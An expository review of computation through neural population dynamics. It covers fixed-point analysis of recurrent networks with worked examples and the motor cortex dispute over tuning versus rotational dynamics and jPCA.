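# Computation through population dynamics and fixed-point analysis of recurrent networks

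## What does it mean to describe a neural network as a dynamical system?

Computation through population dynamics is an approach in neuroscience that explains what a brain area does by how the joint activity of its neurons changes over time. On this view, a motor area produces a reach because its activity starts in a particular pattern and then changes according to a fixed rule, producing the patterns that drive the muscles. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) reviews the use of this approach in the study of movement, timing, decisions and working memory. An older approach, still common, is to examine each neuron separately to find what it responds to.

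Much of the work relies on artificial recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN's state at each moment depends on its previous state and the current input, so activity can continue after the input ends. Researchers can train an RNN to do a laboratory task, but training specifies only the desired output, and how the trained network produces it remains unknown. To find out, Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed locating the states at which activity stops changing, or nearly does, and studying the motion near them. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the research that followed as treating a trained network as a dynamical system, where others had treated it as a black box that turns inputs into outputs.

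### States, trajectories and flow fields

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define a dynamical system as some variables plus the complete rule for how they change over time. In a network of N units the variables are the N activities, and their values at one moment make up the state. For an RNN in continuous time the rule has the form

dx/dt = F(x, u)

where x is the state, u is the input and dx/dt is the velocity of the state. Many artificial networks move in steps instead:

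h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here h is the state, and x now denotes the input. The step form suits text because the network can take in one word at each step. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained networks in this way to recognise what a user's request is for.

Sussillo and Barak's networks show what F can contain. Each unit i follows

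dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_k J_ik r_k + Σ_k B_ik u_k

The first term makes the unit's activity decay. The second sums the unit's input from the network, weighted by the connection weights J, and the third adds external input, weighted by B. The firing rate r_k is a nonlinear function of x_k, often tanh, an S-shaped curve that is close to x near zero and levels off at +1 and −1.

A network's state space has one axis per unit, and each point in it is one pattern of activity of the whole network. Vyas and colleagues introduce the idea with a frictionless pendulum, whose state space is a plane because it has only two variables, position and velocity. When the pendulum is held out to the left and released, its position and velocity oscillate, and the point representing them moves around a closed loop. This path is a trajectory. An arrow drawn at each point of the plane can show the direction and speed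 with which the state would move from there. Together the arrows form the flow field, and any trajectory follows them from its starting point. A push with a finger is an input u. It moves the state off the path given by the arrows while the push lasts, and afterwards the state follows the arrows again.

For neurons, each axis is the firing rate of one neuron. If three neurons fire one, two and zero spikes in a 10-millisecond window, the state is the point (1, 2, 0), and the next window gives the next point. A recording from a hundred neurons needs a hundred axes, which can't be drawn, but the definitions stay the same.

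Applying this description to a brain requires some simplification. No brain circuit is isolated, so Khona and Fiete treat a circuit as effectively autonomous while its inputs stay steady and do not favour one state over another. They also note that researchers commonly define the state as spikes or firing rates alone, leaving out ions, transmitters and everything else inside the cell. This works to the extent that current firing rates are enough to predict the rates a moment later, which has to be tested for each circuit.

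### One unit, worked by hand

The smallest useful example has one unit that feeds back on itself with strength w:

dx/dt = −x + w·tanh(x)

In *Dynamics of Random Neural Networks with Bistable Units*, Stern, Sompolinsky and Abbott (2014) use bistable units to represent clusters of strongly interconnected neurons. They measure time in multiples of the network's time constant.

A fixed point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged while the input stays constant. Here that means dx/dt = 0, or x = w·tanh(x). If w is between 0 and 1, the feedback is weaker than the decay for any nonzero x, because the magnitude of tanh(x) never exceeds that of x. The only fixed point is then x = 0, and activity decays to zero from any starting value.

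With w = 2, the three solutions are x = 0 and, to three decimals, x = ±1.915. (tanh(1.915) is about 0.9575, and twice that is 1.915.) The velocity is about +0.10 at x = 0.1, +0.52 at x = 1, and −1.01 at x = 3. In the flow field, all the arrows on the positive side therefore point towards 1.915, and by symmetry those on the negative side point towards −1.915.

The slope of the velocity at a fixed point determines whether small disturbances grow or shrink. For this equation the slope is −1 + w(1 − tanh²(x)). At x = 0 it equals +1, so the point is unstable, and a displacement of 0.01 grows roughly as e^t, reaching about 0.2 after three time units. At x = ±1.915 the slope is about −0.83, so both points are stable, and a displacement of 0.1 shrinks to 0.043 within one time unit.

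A unit with two stable states can store one bit. Suppose it starts at −1.915 and a constant input u is added to the right-hand side. If u is below about 0.53, the unit still has a stable negative state, slightly shifted, and it returns to −1.915 when the input ends. A stronger input removes that stable state. With u = 1, the unit's state rises and crosses zero after slightly more than three time units. If the input stops after that, the unit's own dynamics carry it to +1.915 and keep it there. Feedback therefore lets the unit retain a trace of the pulse indefinitely, even under small disturbances, whereas a unit without feedback loses most of its activity within about one time unit.

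States like ±1.915 are attractors because nearby trajectories converge to them. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it, which here is all positive values for 1.915 and all negative values for −1.915. Stern and colleagues point out that N such units without connections between them have 2^N stable configurations. In *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits*, Miller (2016) cautions against taking this picture literally in living tissue, where membrane potentials constantly change. An average, such as the mean firing rate of a large group of neurons, may still be stationary.

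### The Jacobian and the test for stability

With more than one unit, a single slope is not enough, because a small change in one unit can alter the velocity of every other unit. The Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of F_i with respect to x_j. In Sussillo and Barak's network, that entry is J_ij times the slope of the nonlinearity at x_j, with 1 subtracted on the diagonal for the decay.

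Linearization approximates the nonlinear dynamics near a fixed point with the linear dynamics given by the Jacobian there. A displacement along an eigenvector of the Jacobian grows or shrinks without changing direction, at a rate set by the eigenvalue λ. In continuous time it evolves as e^(λt), so the fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and their imaginary parts make the state circle the fixed point as it approaches or recedes.

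In discrete time, the Jacobian multiplies the displacement once per step, so after t steps the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has been scaled by λ^t. Stability then requires every eigenvalue to have a magnitude below one.

A discrete version of the one-unit example shows that the two tests agree. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) uses an artificial unit which, without input, follows h(t) = c·h(t−1) + (1−c)·tanh(a·h(t−1)). The paper contains a proof that this unit has one stable state for a between 0 and 1 and two for a above 1. With a = 2 and c = 0.5, the fixed points are 0 and about ±0.958. The derivative is 1.5 at zero, so disturbances there grow by half at each step, and about 0.58 at the outer points, so disturbances there shrink. Each derivative is one plus half the corresponding slope in the continuous version, which is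 +1 at zero and −0.83 at the outer points.

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues justify the linear approximation with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization near a fixed point. The theorem applies only if no eigenvalue lies exactly on the border between growth and decay, which is a real part of zero in continuous time and a magnitude of one in discrete time. Even then, the guarantee covers only some neighbourhood of the fixed point. Finding the fixed points of a network with a thousand units takes a numerical search.

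### Saddles, line attractors and limit cycles

Two of the one-unit memories, with w = 2 and no connection between them, form a system whose state space is a plane. It has nine fixed points, one for each pairing of −1.915, 0 and 1.915. Four are attractors, and (0, 0) repels in both directions. The other four are saddles, fixed points that attract along some directions and repel along others. At (0, 1.915), for example, the Jacobian has eigenvalues +1 and −0.83, so after a small disturbance the second unit returns to 1.915 while the first moves away from 0.

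Saddles can act as decision points in a network's dynamics. States on either side of the line x₁ = 0 end in different attractors, while states on the line flow into a saddle, except for the origin, which stays where it is. In high-dimensional networks, Sussillo and Barak single out saddles with one unstable direction, because such a saddle can gather trajectories from a large volume of state space and send them to one of two attractors. A small input that arrives while the state is near the saddle determines which one.

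A second pair of units shows how a network can accumulate. Let both be linear and let each excite the other with weight 1:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂ + u

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁

Without input, every state with x₁ = x₂ is a fixed point. The Jacobian has eigenvalue 0 along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and eigenvalue −2 perpendicular to it, so the state moves quickly to the diagonal and stays at the point it reaches. This is a line attractor, a line of fixed or slow points along which a network can hold a continuous value. An input u moves the average of the two activities at the rate u/2. If the inputs add up to 4, both units settle at 2, whether the input came in one burst or several. Khona and Fiete describe the circuit that holds the eyes in place in these terms. It turns brief eye-movement commands into steady signals that persist even in the dark.

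The arrangement needs precise tuning because feedback has to cancel decay. If the two weights are lowered from 1 to 0.99, the eigenvalue along the line becomes −0.01, and about 63 per cent of the stored value is gone after a hundred time units. At 1.01 the value grows without limit. Even with perfect tuning, noise alters the stored value, because the dynamics erase disturbances across the line but not those along it, which add up like a random walk. Miller notes that a row of separate attractors close together can resemble a line attractor and is more robust.

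In trained networks, "line attractor" usually means an approximate one. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) measures how good the approximation is by converting each eigenvalue λ of a discrete-time network into a memory length of 1/|log|λ|| steps. A magnitude of 0.99 gives about a hundred steps, and the length grows without bound as the magnitude approaches one. A perfect line attractor has an eigenvalue of magnitude exactly one, so the Hartman–Grobman theorem does not apply to it. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) treats line and ring attractors as intuitive notions that lacked exact definitions, and defines them by reducing trained RNNs to low-dimensional nonlinear models.

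A limit cycle is a closed loop that attracts nearby trajectories, and it lets a network keep a rhythm. After a push, a system with a limit cycle returns to the same loop, perhaps a little ahead of or behind its earlier timing. A frictionless pendulum instead stays on the larger or smaller loop where the push put it, so its loops are not limit cycles. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, consider limit cycles the likely source of the elliptical trajectories in the motor cortex of monkeys making cycling movements. Miller builds a limit cycle from an excitatory and an inhibitory unit, with an unstable fixed point inside the loop. With other connection strengths and excitabilities, the same wiring diagram produces a single point attractor and no rhythm, so a map of which neurons connect to which does not determine the dynamics.

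### Looking at many dimensions at once

Researchers mostly use principal component analysis (PCA) to plot trajectories in a large network. PCA finds the direction in state space along which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers plot the states along the first two or three directions, and the share of variance outside these directions measures how much the plot leaves out. For the two-unit accumulator, the first direction would be close to the diagonal and capture nearly all the variance.

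A few components often explain most of the variance in a trained network's states. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues ran test sentences through networks with 20 recurrent units and found that explaining 95 per cent of the variance took four components for two types of unit and five for a third. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a review is favourable. Two or three components explained about 90 per cent of the variance in these networks, while the states of untrained networks spread over many more dimensions. Vyas and colleagues nonetheless advise against taking measurements from a two- or three-dimensional plot. Quantitative work should keep enough dimensions to explain nearly all of the variance.

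### Other accounts of the same network

In the dynamical account, the two-unit accumulator has a line of fixed points, and inputs push the state along it. Tuning is the dependence of one neuron's firing rate on an outside variable, such as the direction of a reach. Someone describing the accumulator by its tuning would report that each unit's activity rises in proportion to the total input so far. They would treat that relationship as the unit's role and could stop there, without explaining how the activity persists after the input ends.

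A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activity. A circuit is a set of units or features and the weighted connections through which they carry out a computation. In a feature-and-circuit account, the diagonal direction would be the feature "total input so far", and the two excitatory connections would be the circuit that maintains it.

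In a network of two units, it matters little whether we describe each unit's activity over time or the joint state of both. The networks that read reviews have far more units, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the activity of single units hard to interpret by inspection. The joint state, however, moved in an orderly way towards one end of a line or the other, depending on whether the incoming words were favourable or unfavourable.

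## Why did motor neuroscience turn from single neurons to population dynamics?

In the 1870s Fritsch and Hitzig located the motor cortex by applying electric current to the surface of the brain and noting where it produced movement. Twentieth-century physiologists wanted to know how the firing of neurons in this area relates to the movement. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* (Wang, Chen and Cui, 2022) traces their approach to vision research, where a neuron's response depends on properties of the stimulus. The physiologists looked for properties of movement that would play the same role.

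### Tuning to the direction of a reach

In the early 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues found that the firing of many cells in the primary motor cortex (M1) varied with the direction of a reach. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes their experiment. A monkey sat at a table with one light in the centre and eight in a circle around it. The monkey moved a handle to the centre light, held it there for a few seconds, and then moved it to whichever outer light came on. About 75 per cent of the M1 cells that were active during these movements changed their firing in an orderly way with direction. Each fired most for reaches in one direction, its preferred direction, and gradually less for directions farther away.

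A cosine describes this pattern well:

D = b + a·cos(θ − PD)

D is the firing rate, θ is the direction of the reach, PD is the neuron's preferred direction, b is the baseline rate and a is the depth of modulation. A neuron with a baseline of 20 spikes per second, a modulation depth of 15 and a preferred direction of 90 degrees fires at 35 spikes per second for a reach at 90 degrees, 27.5 for a reach at 30 degrees and 5 for a reach at 270 degrees.

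A rate of 27.5 also fits a reach at 150 degrees, so this neuron alone can't identify the direction. Georgopoulos therefore combined many neurons in a population vector. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* describes it as a sum in which each neuron contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, whose length depends on the neuron's firing. In the version Wang and colleagues describe, the length is the firing rate minus the baseline. Suppose four neurons each have a modulation of 15, with preferred directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. For a reach at 30 degrees, their lengths are about 13, 7.5, −13 and −7.5. An arrow with a negative length points the opposite way, so the arrows add up to 26 along 0 degrees and 15 along 90, and their sum points at 30 degrees.

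The population vector also became useful outside the laboratory, in interfaces that let people or animals control a device with their brain activity. *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching* (Moran and Schwartz, 1999) extended the scheme with a single equation that relates a cell's firing to the direction and speed of the hand.

### Where tuning ran into trouble

Many neurons in the motor cortex fit a cosine tuning curve only briefly. Their firing can rise and fall several times during one short reach, and their preferred direction can change. Many also become active before the movement starts, while the monkey knows the target but has to wait. If a neuron coded for direction, its preferred direction during the wait should carry over to the movement. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues reported an average correlation of nearly zero between the two preferences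 in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012).

Researchers also disagreed about which parameter the neurons represent, as there was evidence for force, joint angle, speed, direction, posture and the path of the hand. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment that tried to separate these candidates. Monkeys made the same movements while gripping a handle in three different postures, so that the direction in space no longer determined which muscles had to contract. The results suggested that M1 represents both muscles and movements.

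The reaching task makes it hard to tell which movement variable a neuron follows. If a monkey makes straight reaches of equal length and timing in all directions, the hand's sideways displacement, velocity and acceleration at any moment are all proportional to the cosine of the reach angle. A cosine will therefore fit the neuron's firing equally well whether the neuron follows displacement, velocity or acceleration.

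One response was to add parameters. In the general form of the tuning account, the firing rate of neuron n is some function of a list of movement parameters, with a delay particular to that neuron:

r_n(t − τ_n) = f_n[param₁(t), param₂(t), param₃(t), …]

A longer list improves the fit. Wang and colleagues object that it leads to ever more complicated descriptions that do not generalize.

In *Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?* (1992), Eberhard Fetz raised a more basic doubt. He found the idea of coded movement parameters attractive but poorly supported. He argued that the brain might control movement without explicitly coding such parameters anywhere, and that recordings of single neurons sample only a small part of a large system. He still regarded the recordings as clues to the underlying computation. In a later review, *Cortical mechanisms controlling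 limb movement* (1993), he expressed some hope that neural network models could combine them into working simulations.

### Preparing a movement without making it

Churchland and colleagues set the tuning equation against a dynamical one:

dr/dt = f(r) + u

The state r is the list of all firing rates, u is again the external input, and movement parameters no longer appear. Preparation brings the population to a starting state suited to the intended reach, and from there the dynamics produce the patterns that drive the muscles. A neuron still fires differently for different reaches because they start from different states, so it looks tuned, but this tuning is a by-product of the dynamics.

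This account has to explain why preparatory activity doesn't move the arm. The changes in different neurons' firing rates could cancel out at the muscle. Suppose a muscle receives the sum of two neurons' firing rates, and both fire at 20 spikes per second at rest. The rates change to 30 and 10 to prepare one reach, and to 12 and 28 to prepare another. The sum stays at 40 in both cases, so the muscle's drive doesn't change, although the population is in a different state for each reach. Directions in state space along which activity can change without affecting the muscles are called output-null. With N neurons and m muscles, there are at least N − m independent output-null directions, provided that each muscle's drive is a weighted sum of firing rates.

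After the go cue, the dynamics can turn the hidden difference into muscle drive. Let d be the difference between the two rates and s the departure of their sum from 40, and let them follow

ds/dt = ωd

dd/dt = −ωs

From the first starting state, where d = 20 and s = 0, the muscle drive changes as 20·sin(ωt), so it rises and then falls. From the second, where d = −16, it changes as −16·sin(ωt), so it falls and then rises. The same rule thus produces different movements from different starting states. While the animal waits, an input must cancel the dynamics to hold the state in place.

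Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, trained an RNN with 200 units. The network receives the target position and a hold signal, and must produce hand velocity once the hold signal ends. Because the output must stay at zero during the wait, the units' preparatory activity has to cancel out at the output.

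Recordings agree with the general scheme. Almani and colleagues report that preparatory activity in the motor cortex is output-null, and that preparatory and movement activity occupy nearly orthogonal sets of directions. A linear transformation can still explain how activity passes from the preparatory directions to the movement directions, as Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues (2023) note in *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*.

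### Rotations in the motor cortex

Churchland and colleagues reasoned that if the motor cortex generates movement through its dynamics, those dynamics should be visible in the population activity. They looked for rotation because many animals produce movement through rhythmic activity. The population state rotated in a swimming leech and a walking monkey, as expected for rhythmic movements. Reaching was a harder test because a single reach does not repeat.

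Four rhesus monkeys saw a target, waited, and reached after a go cue. Two made straight reaches at two distances and two instructed speeds. The other two made both straight reaches and reaches that curved around barriers. The team recorded 469 single neurons with conventional electrodes and another 364 units, each of which could be one neuron or a mixture of several, with implanted arrays. The recordings came from M1 and the adjacent premotor cortex and made up nine datasets, each covering 27 to 108 kinds of reach. Firing rates were averages over many repetitions, with a mean of 810 trials per neuron.

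To find rotations the team devised a method called jPCA, which works as follows:

1. Rescale the firing rates so that the most active neurons do not dominate. At each moment, subtract each neuron's average over all reaches, so that only differences between reaches remain.
2. Take 200 milliseconds of activity, starting just before it begins to change rapidly, and sample it every 10 milliseconds. Apply PCA and keep the first six components, so that six numbers describe the state x.
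3. Compute the velocity of the state from the difference between successive samples.
4. Find the skew-symmetric matrix M that best predicts the velocity from the state, by the rule dx/dt = Mx.
5. Take the pair of eigenvalues of M with the largest magnitude, and project the activity onto the plane that their eigenvectors define.

In a skew-symmetric matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the negative of the entry in row j and column i, and the diagonal is zero. With two dimensions this leaves a single free number ω:

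dx₁/dt = −ωx₂

dx₂/dt = ωx₁

The velocity is always at right angles to the state, so the state circles the origin at a constant distance and at ω radians per second. The eigenvalues are ±iω. In six dimensions, the matrix has 15 free parameters, compared with 36 for an unconstrained matrix, and describes rotation in three planes. The fitted system has a fixed point at the origin by construction. jPCA does not search for fixed points, unlike the analysis of a trained network.

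The method finds the best rotation even when that rotation is weak, so a plot of circles needs a measure of how well the rotation fits. Churchland and colleagues found that M predicted the velocity nearly as well as the best unconstrained matrix did. The plane with the strongest rotation contained 28 per cent of the variance on average, about as much as the second and third principal components together. Two or three planes, with rotations at different frequencies, together contained 50 to 70 per cent. In each dataset the state rotated in the same direction for all reaches, even those that went in opposite directions or curved opposite ways. The preparatory state determined where on the circle each rotation began.

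The rotations were brief, lasting 1 to 1.5 cycles. They were not faster for faster reaches, contrary to what most theories of the motor cortex would have predicted. In the two monkeys instructed how fast to reach, the rotation rates were 9.8 and 13.5 radians per second for slow reaches and slightly lower, 8.8 and 12.2, for fast ones. At 12.2 radians per second, the neural state rotates about 140 degrees in 200 milliseconds. The rotations were larger for fast reaches.

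Several controls tested whether jPCA finds rotations in any data. It found none in shuffled data or in recordings from the walking monkey during periods when it stood still. The team also simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity and speed, matching each simulated population to a real one in size, firing rates and noise. It simulated others sensitive to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The simulated populations showed no consistent rotations. Electrical recordings from the monkeys' muscles showed only weak rotations, even though muscle activity also rises and falls several times during a reach. Rotation requires pairs of such patterns about 90 degrees apart in phase, and the muscle recordings lacked such pairs.

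The motor cortex could nevertheless drive muscles through rotations. The team showed this was possible by fitting the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle, as the sum of two oscillations, in one dataset at 2.8 and 0.3 hertz. The frequencies were the same for all reaches, and the correlation with the recordings was between 0.97 and 0.99. However, the fit had considerable freedom, since each reach had its own two amplitudes, two phases and offset.

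Churchland and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex is best understood as a system that generates movement through lawful dynamics, and they hoped this view would take the field beyond the controversy over what single neurons code. They were more cautious about where the dynamics come from. They could arise within the motor cortex or in loops through the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain. Feedback from the limb could also contribute, though not during the first 150 milliseconds or so, before the hand moves. Research on decisions in the prefrontal cortex also shifted towards population dynamics. In the motor cortex, the rotations became the subject of a long dispute.

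### Neurons that fire in sequence

The simulated neurons in the 2012 controls all had the same delay between firing and movement, whereas delays vary among real neurons. Michaels and colleagues found a spread of delays with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds in Moran and Schwartz's data, and simulated 200 cosine-tuned neurons with a similar spread. jPCA found rotations in the simulated activity. The fit constrained to rotations was 79 per cent as good as the unconstrained fit, compared with 77 per cent for recordings from one of Churchland's monkeys.

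If many neurons produce the same bump of activity at different times, PCA gives components that resemble sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency, even though no neuron oscillates. A sine plotted against a cosine makes a circle, so these components can look like rotational dynamics. The effect grew quickly once the delays were spread over a longer time than each neuron's activity lasted. jPCA alone therefore can't distinguish a dynamical system from tuned neurons with different delays.

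Michaels and colleagues still favoured the dynamical account because of a further test. They reassigned each neuron's activity among the different reaches, separately for each neuron. They then kept swapping reaches within neurons until the covariance between neurons was at least 95 per cent similar to the original. In a dynamical model, the whole population shares an amplitude and phase for each reach, so the reassignment should weaken the rotation. In the tuned population, the rotation comes from each neuron's own delay, so it should remain after the reassignment.

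Over a thousand repetitions, the reassigned data from the tuned population often rotated as strongly as the original (p = 0.71). Reassignment removed much of the rotation from the dynamical model (p < 0.001), and also from the monkey recordings and the trained RNN. A richer tuning model, with sensitivity to position and acceleration and with varied delays, also did not show significant rotation, though less clearly (p = 0.09). The test needed more than about 30 neurons and 8 kinds of reach. It can also miss real dynamics, for instance if every reach has the same phase, and Michaels and colleagues offered it as an additional control.

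Their RNN also showed why tuning had looked convincing. A velocity-tuning model explained much of its units' activity (mean adjusted R² of 0.63), and a population vector recovered the direction of the reach. The regression also found a range of delays between unit activity and movement, although the network contained no such fixed delays. But the units' preferred directions changed quickly after the go cue. A population vector can therefore decode reach direction well even when the units have no stable tuning.

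Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, drew a much harsher conclusion from timing. They reanalysed 218 units from one of Churchland's monkeys and sorted them by the time of their peak firing. The units peaked one after another, in roughly the same order for all 108 kinds of reach. Two neurons whose activity follows a sine and a cosine trace a circle when plotted against each other, and the direction stays the same as long as the same neuron leads. On this reading, the rotations are a way of displaying the sequence. A sequence reveals little about the mechanism because it can have many causes, including a common input or successive stages of processing.

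Lebedev and colleagues supported this with a deliberately crude simulation. Each neuron produced one bump of activity, slightly later than its neighbour's, with a random size for each reach. At first jPCA returned noise, because it subtracts the average across reaches, which removed most of the shared sequence. Circles appeared when the whole sequence began 150 milliseconds later in half of the reaches, or when they skipped the subtraction. No circles appeared when all neurons fired at the same time.

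Researchers disagree about whether to subtract the average across reaches. Churchland and colleagues subtracted it because a pattern common to all reaches gives only one view of the dynamics and might have a trivial cause. Lebedev and colleagues consider the subtraction arbitrary, since the equation describes actual firing rates and contains no such average. Their simulation shows that a shared sequence can remain after the subtraction if its timing varies between reaches, but the 150-millisecond shift they used is large compared with the 200 milliseconds of activity in the original analysis.

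Lebedev and colleagues also used linear regression to map the recordings onto a figure eight, and argued that nobody would take that for a mechanism. This comparison is weaker because they chose the figure eight in advance as the regression target, whereas jPCA has no target curve and has to predict the velocity from the state. Lebedev and colleagues also suspected that the permutations used by Michaels and colleagues had left data on which jPCA fails for technical reasons. That may be true of simple shuffling, but it is less persuasive for the covariance-matched version, in which jPCA did recover rotations from the tuned population.

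*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) extends the point about sequences. Across several sets of recordings, it finds that the rotations are consistently explained by a travelling wave, in which activity passes through the population in order. It concludes that the two are typically the same phenomenon and that earlier interpretations need revising. Internal dynamics could still produce the rotations, because a recurrent network can generate a wave as well as receive one.

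### Reaching and grasping

If jPCA produced rotations from any active population, they should appear in every motor task. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Population Dynamics in Motor Cortex Are Different for Reach and Grasp*, tested this with monkeys that kept their arms still and grasped objects a robot brought to their hand. The responses of single M1 neurons were as varied as during reaching, but rotations in the population were weak or absent. An unconstrained linear model also predicted the velocity of the population state far less well than for reaching.

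Because the dynamics of grasping might be nonlinear or need more dimensions, Suresh and colleagues also used LFADS, a neural network method that infers underlying dynamics from single-trial activity and uses them to clean up the firing rates. LFADS should help only if the population behaves like a dynamical system. It raised the R² for decoding joint angles from 0.57 to 0.93 during reaching but made little difference during grasping.

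They also measured tangling, which is high when the state passes through nearly the same point at two moments but moves on in different directions. A circular path has no tangling, but a figure eight is highly tangled where it crosses itself. At the crossing, the state alone does not determine which way it goes next, so something outside must. During reaching, activity in M1 was much less tangled than the movement of the arm. During grasping, it was at least as tangled as the movement of the hand, and about as tangled as activity in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body.

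Low tangling is a better argument for the dynamical account than the rotations are, because it means that the current state largely determines the next one, as the equation dr/dt = f(r) requires. Suresh and colleagues credit the measure to Russo and colleagues, who had already found that M1 activity during reaching is less tangled than muscle activity. The result for grasping limits how far the account extends. Grasping may involve stronger inputs that change activity in ways the internal dynamics would not. Suresh and colleagues also could not rule out that grasping has dynamics in more dimensions than their recordings could resolve.

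### Feedback through the arm

Clear dynamics in the motor cortex need not come from connections within it, because the arm has its own dynamics and the brain continuously receives signals about the arm's position and speed. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, built networks that controlled a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay, and learned to reach for targets and to return the arm to its place after a push. jPCA showed rotations in both tasks.

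Kalidindi and colleagues then trained networks without recurrent connections, whose activity could change over time only because their input did. These networks also performed the tasks, and their activity also rotated. During reaching, the two strongest planes contained 82 per cent of the variance, and the constrained fit had an R² of 0.46. This was significantly better than for surrogate data with the same covariances (p = 0.01), though the unconstrained fit was not. The rotation came from the arm, whose position lags behind its velocity, as a pendulum's does, so a plot of one against the other curves round. When the networks instead followed a target at constant speed, this relationship no longer held and the rotations nearly disappeared, even in networks with recurrent connections.

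The monkeys' brains showed similar activity. After a push to the arm, the activity of 553 neurons in the motor cortex rotated clearly, with an R² of 0.41 for the constrained fit. So did the activity of 219 neurons in somatosensory and parietal areas, with an R² of 0.49. In two monkeys, somatosensory cortex activity also rotated during ordinary reaching. Suresh and colleagues had treated this area as driven by its inputs, so it should have no autonomous dynamics. If its activity rotates too, rotation alone can't show that an area has autonomous dynamics.

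Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback account does not explain the complex activity that begins in the motor cortex 100 to 150 milliseconds before the arm moves, when there is no movement to sense. Processing inside the brain must produce this early activity, possibly with input from other areas. They also reject the view that rotations are trivial. The supplementary motor area, which also takes part in movement, does not show them during reaching, and the hand area of the motor cortex does not show them during grasping alone.

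Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues fitted a model to M1 recordings from monkeys reaching for one of eight targets, to find out how much of the activity comes from input and how much from recurrent connections. Their model combines the two traditions. Each neuron has one preferred direction for preparation and another for movement, and the strength of the connection between two neurons depends on how far apart their preferred directions are. If the connections are weak, inputs that carry information about direction have to shape the activity throughout, whereas strong connections let the network maintain the pattern by itself. Many combinations of input and connection strength reproduced the recordings.

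Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues chose among these solutions by penalizing large external inputs, reasoning that these probably take more energy than local ones. In the solution that needed the least external input, external signals shaped the activity during preparation and recurrent connections dominated during movement. This fits the idea of an initial state followed by internal dynamics, but it depends on the penalty, because other solutions were also compatible with the recordings.

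Researchers still use jPCA but interpret its results more cautiously. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex during typing* applies it to 30 kinds of finger movement. *Methylphenidate modulates motor cortical dynamics and behavior* treats the rotations as a large and reliable signal but notes that their relation to sensory feedback is still being studied. Researchers have also returned to describing neural activity in terms of movement parameters. *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently* looks for such parameters in population activity in three monkeys.

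Wang and colleagues' 2022 review of the dispute found that later studies tended to support part of each position, that the rotations are a by-product but a dynamical system still explains population activity during reaching better than tuning does. The rotations still compactly describe how activity in the motor cortex changes during a reach. To find what generates them, experimenters have to intervene, by blocking an input or by pushing the activity off its path and observing where it goes. Kalidindi and colleagues cite one such result, that movements depend on input from the motor thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. This is evidence against the idea that the motor cortex runs entirely on its own after the go cue, but it doesn't show how much of the rotational pattern comes from that input.

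## How are the fixed points of a trained network found and read?

The fixed points of the one-unit memory are the three solutions of x = 2·tanh(x). In a network with a thousand units, a fixed point must satisfy a thousand coupled equations, and nobody knows beforehand how many solutions there are. The simplest search is to run the network from many starting states and note where its activity settles, which finds attractors. Sussillo and Barak add that running the dynamics backwards finds repellers, from which activity departs in every direction, but neither kind of run finds a saddle.

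Running a simulation backward in time doesn't make a saddle easier to reach, because it only swaps the saddle's attracting and repelling directions. To reach the saddle, a state would have to start exactly on the attracting directions, and even then rounding errors are enough to push it off. If the repelling direction has an eigenvalue of 0.37, an error of one millionth along it grows to size 1 in under 40 time units.

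### Minimizing the speed

Sussillo and Barak therefore turn the search into a minimization. They define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

where F(x) is the velocity of the state. This speed function is half the squared speed, which is also the formula for the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the fixed points.

An optimizer that lowers q does not follow the network's trajectories, so it can approach a fixed point that the network would move away from. Close to a fixed point, the velocity is approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian and δ the displacement, so q, half the squared speed, is approximately ½|Jδ|². As long as J has no zero eigenvalue, q rises in every direction from the fixed point, whether displacements in that direction grow or decay. Attractors, saddles and repellers are therefore all local minima of q.

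The optimizer needs the gradient of q:

∂q/∂x_i = Σ_k (∂F_k/∂x_i)·F_k

In matrix form this is JᵀF, and it can vanish in three ways:

1. The velocity F is zero, so the state is a fixed point.
2. Every entry of the Jacobian is zero. In the networks that Sussillo and Barak study, each unit's connection to itself would have to cancel its decay exactly, and there could be no connections between units.
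3. F is not zero, but Jᵀ maps it to zero. A small displacement in any direction then leaves the speed unchanged, to first order.

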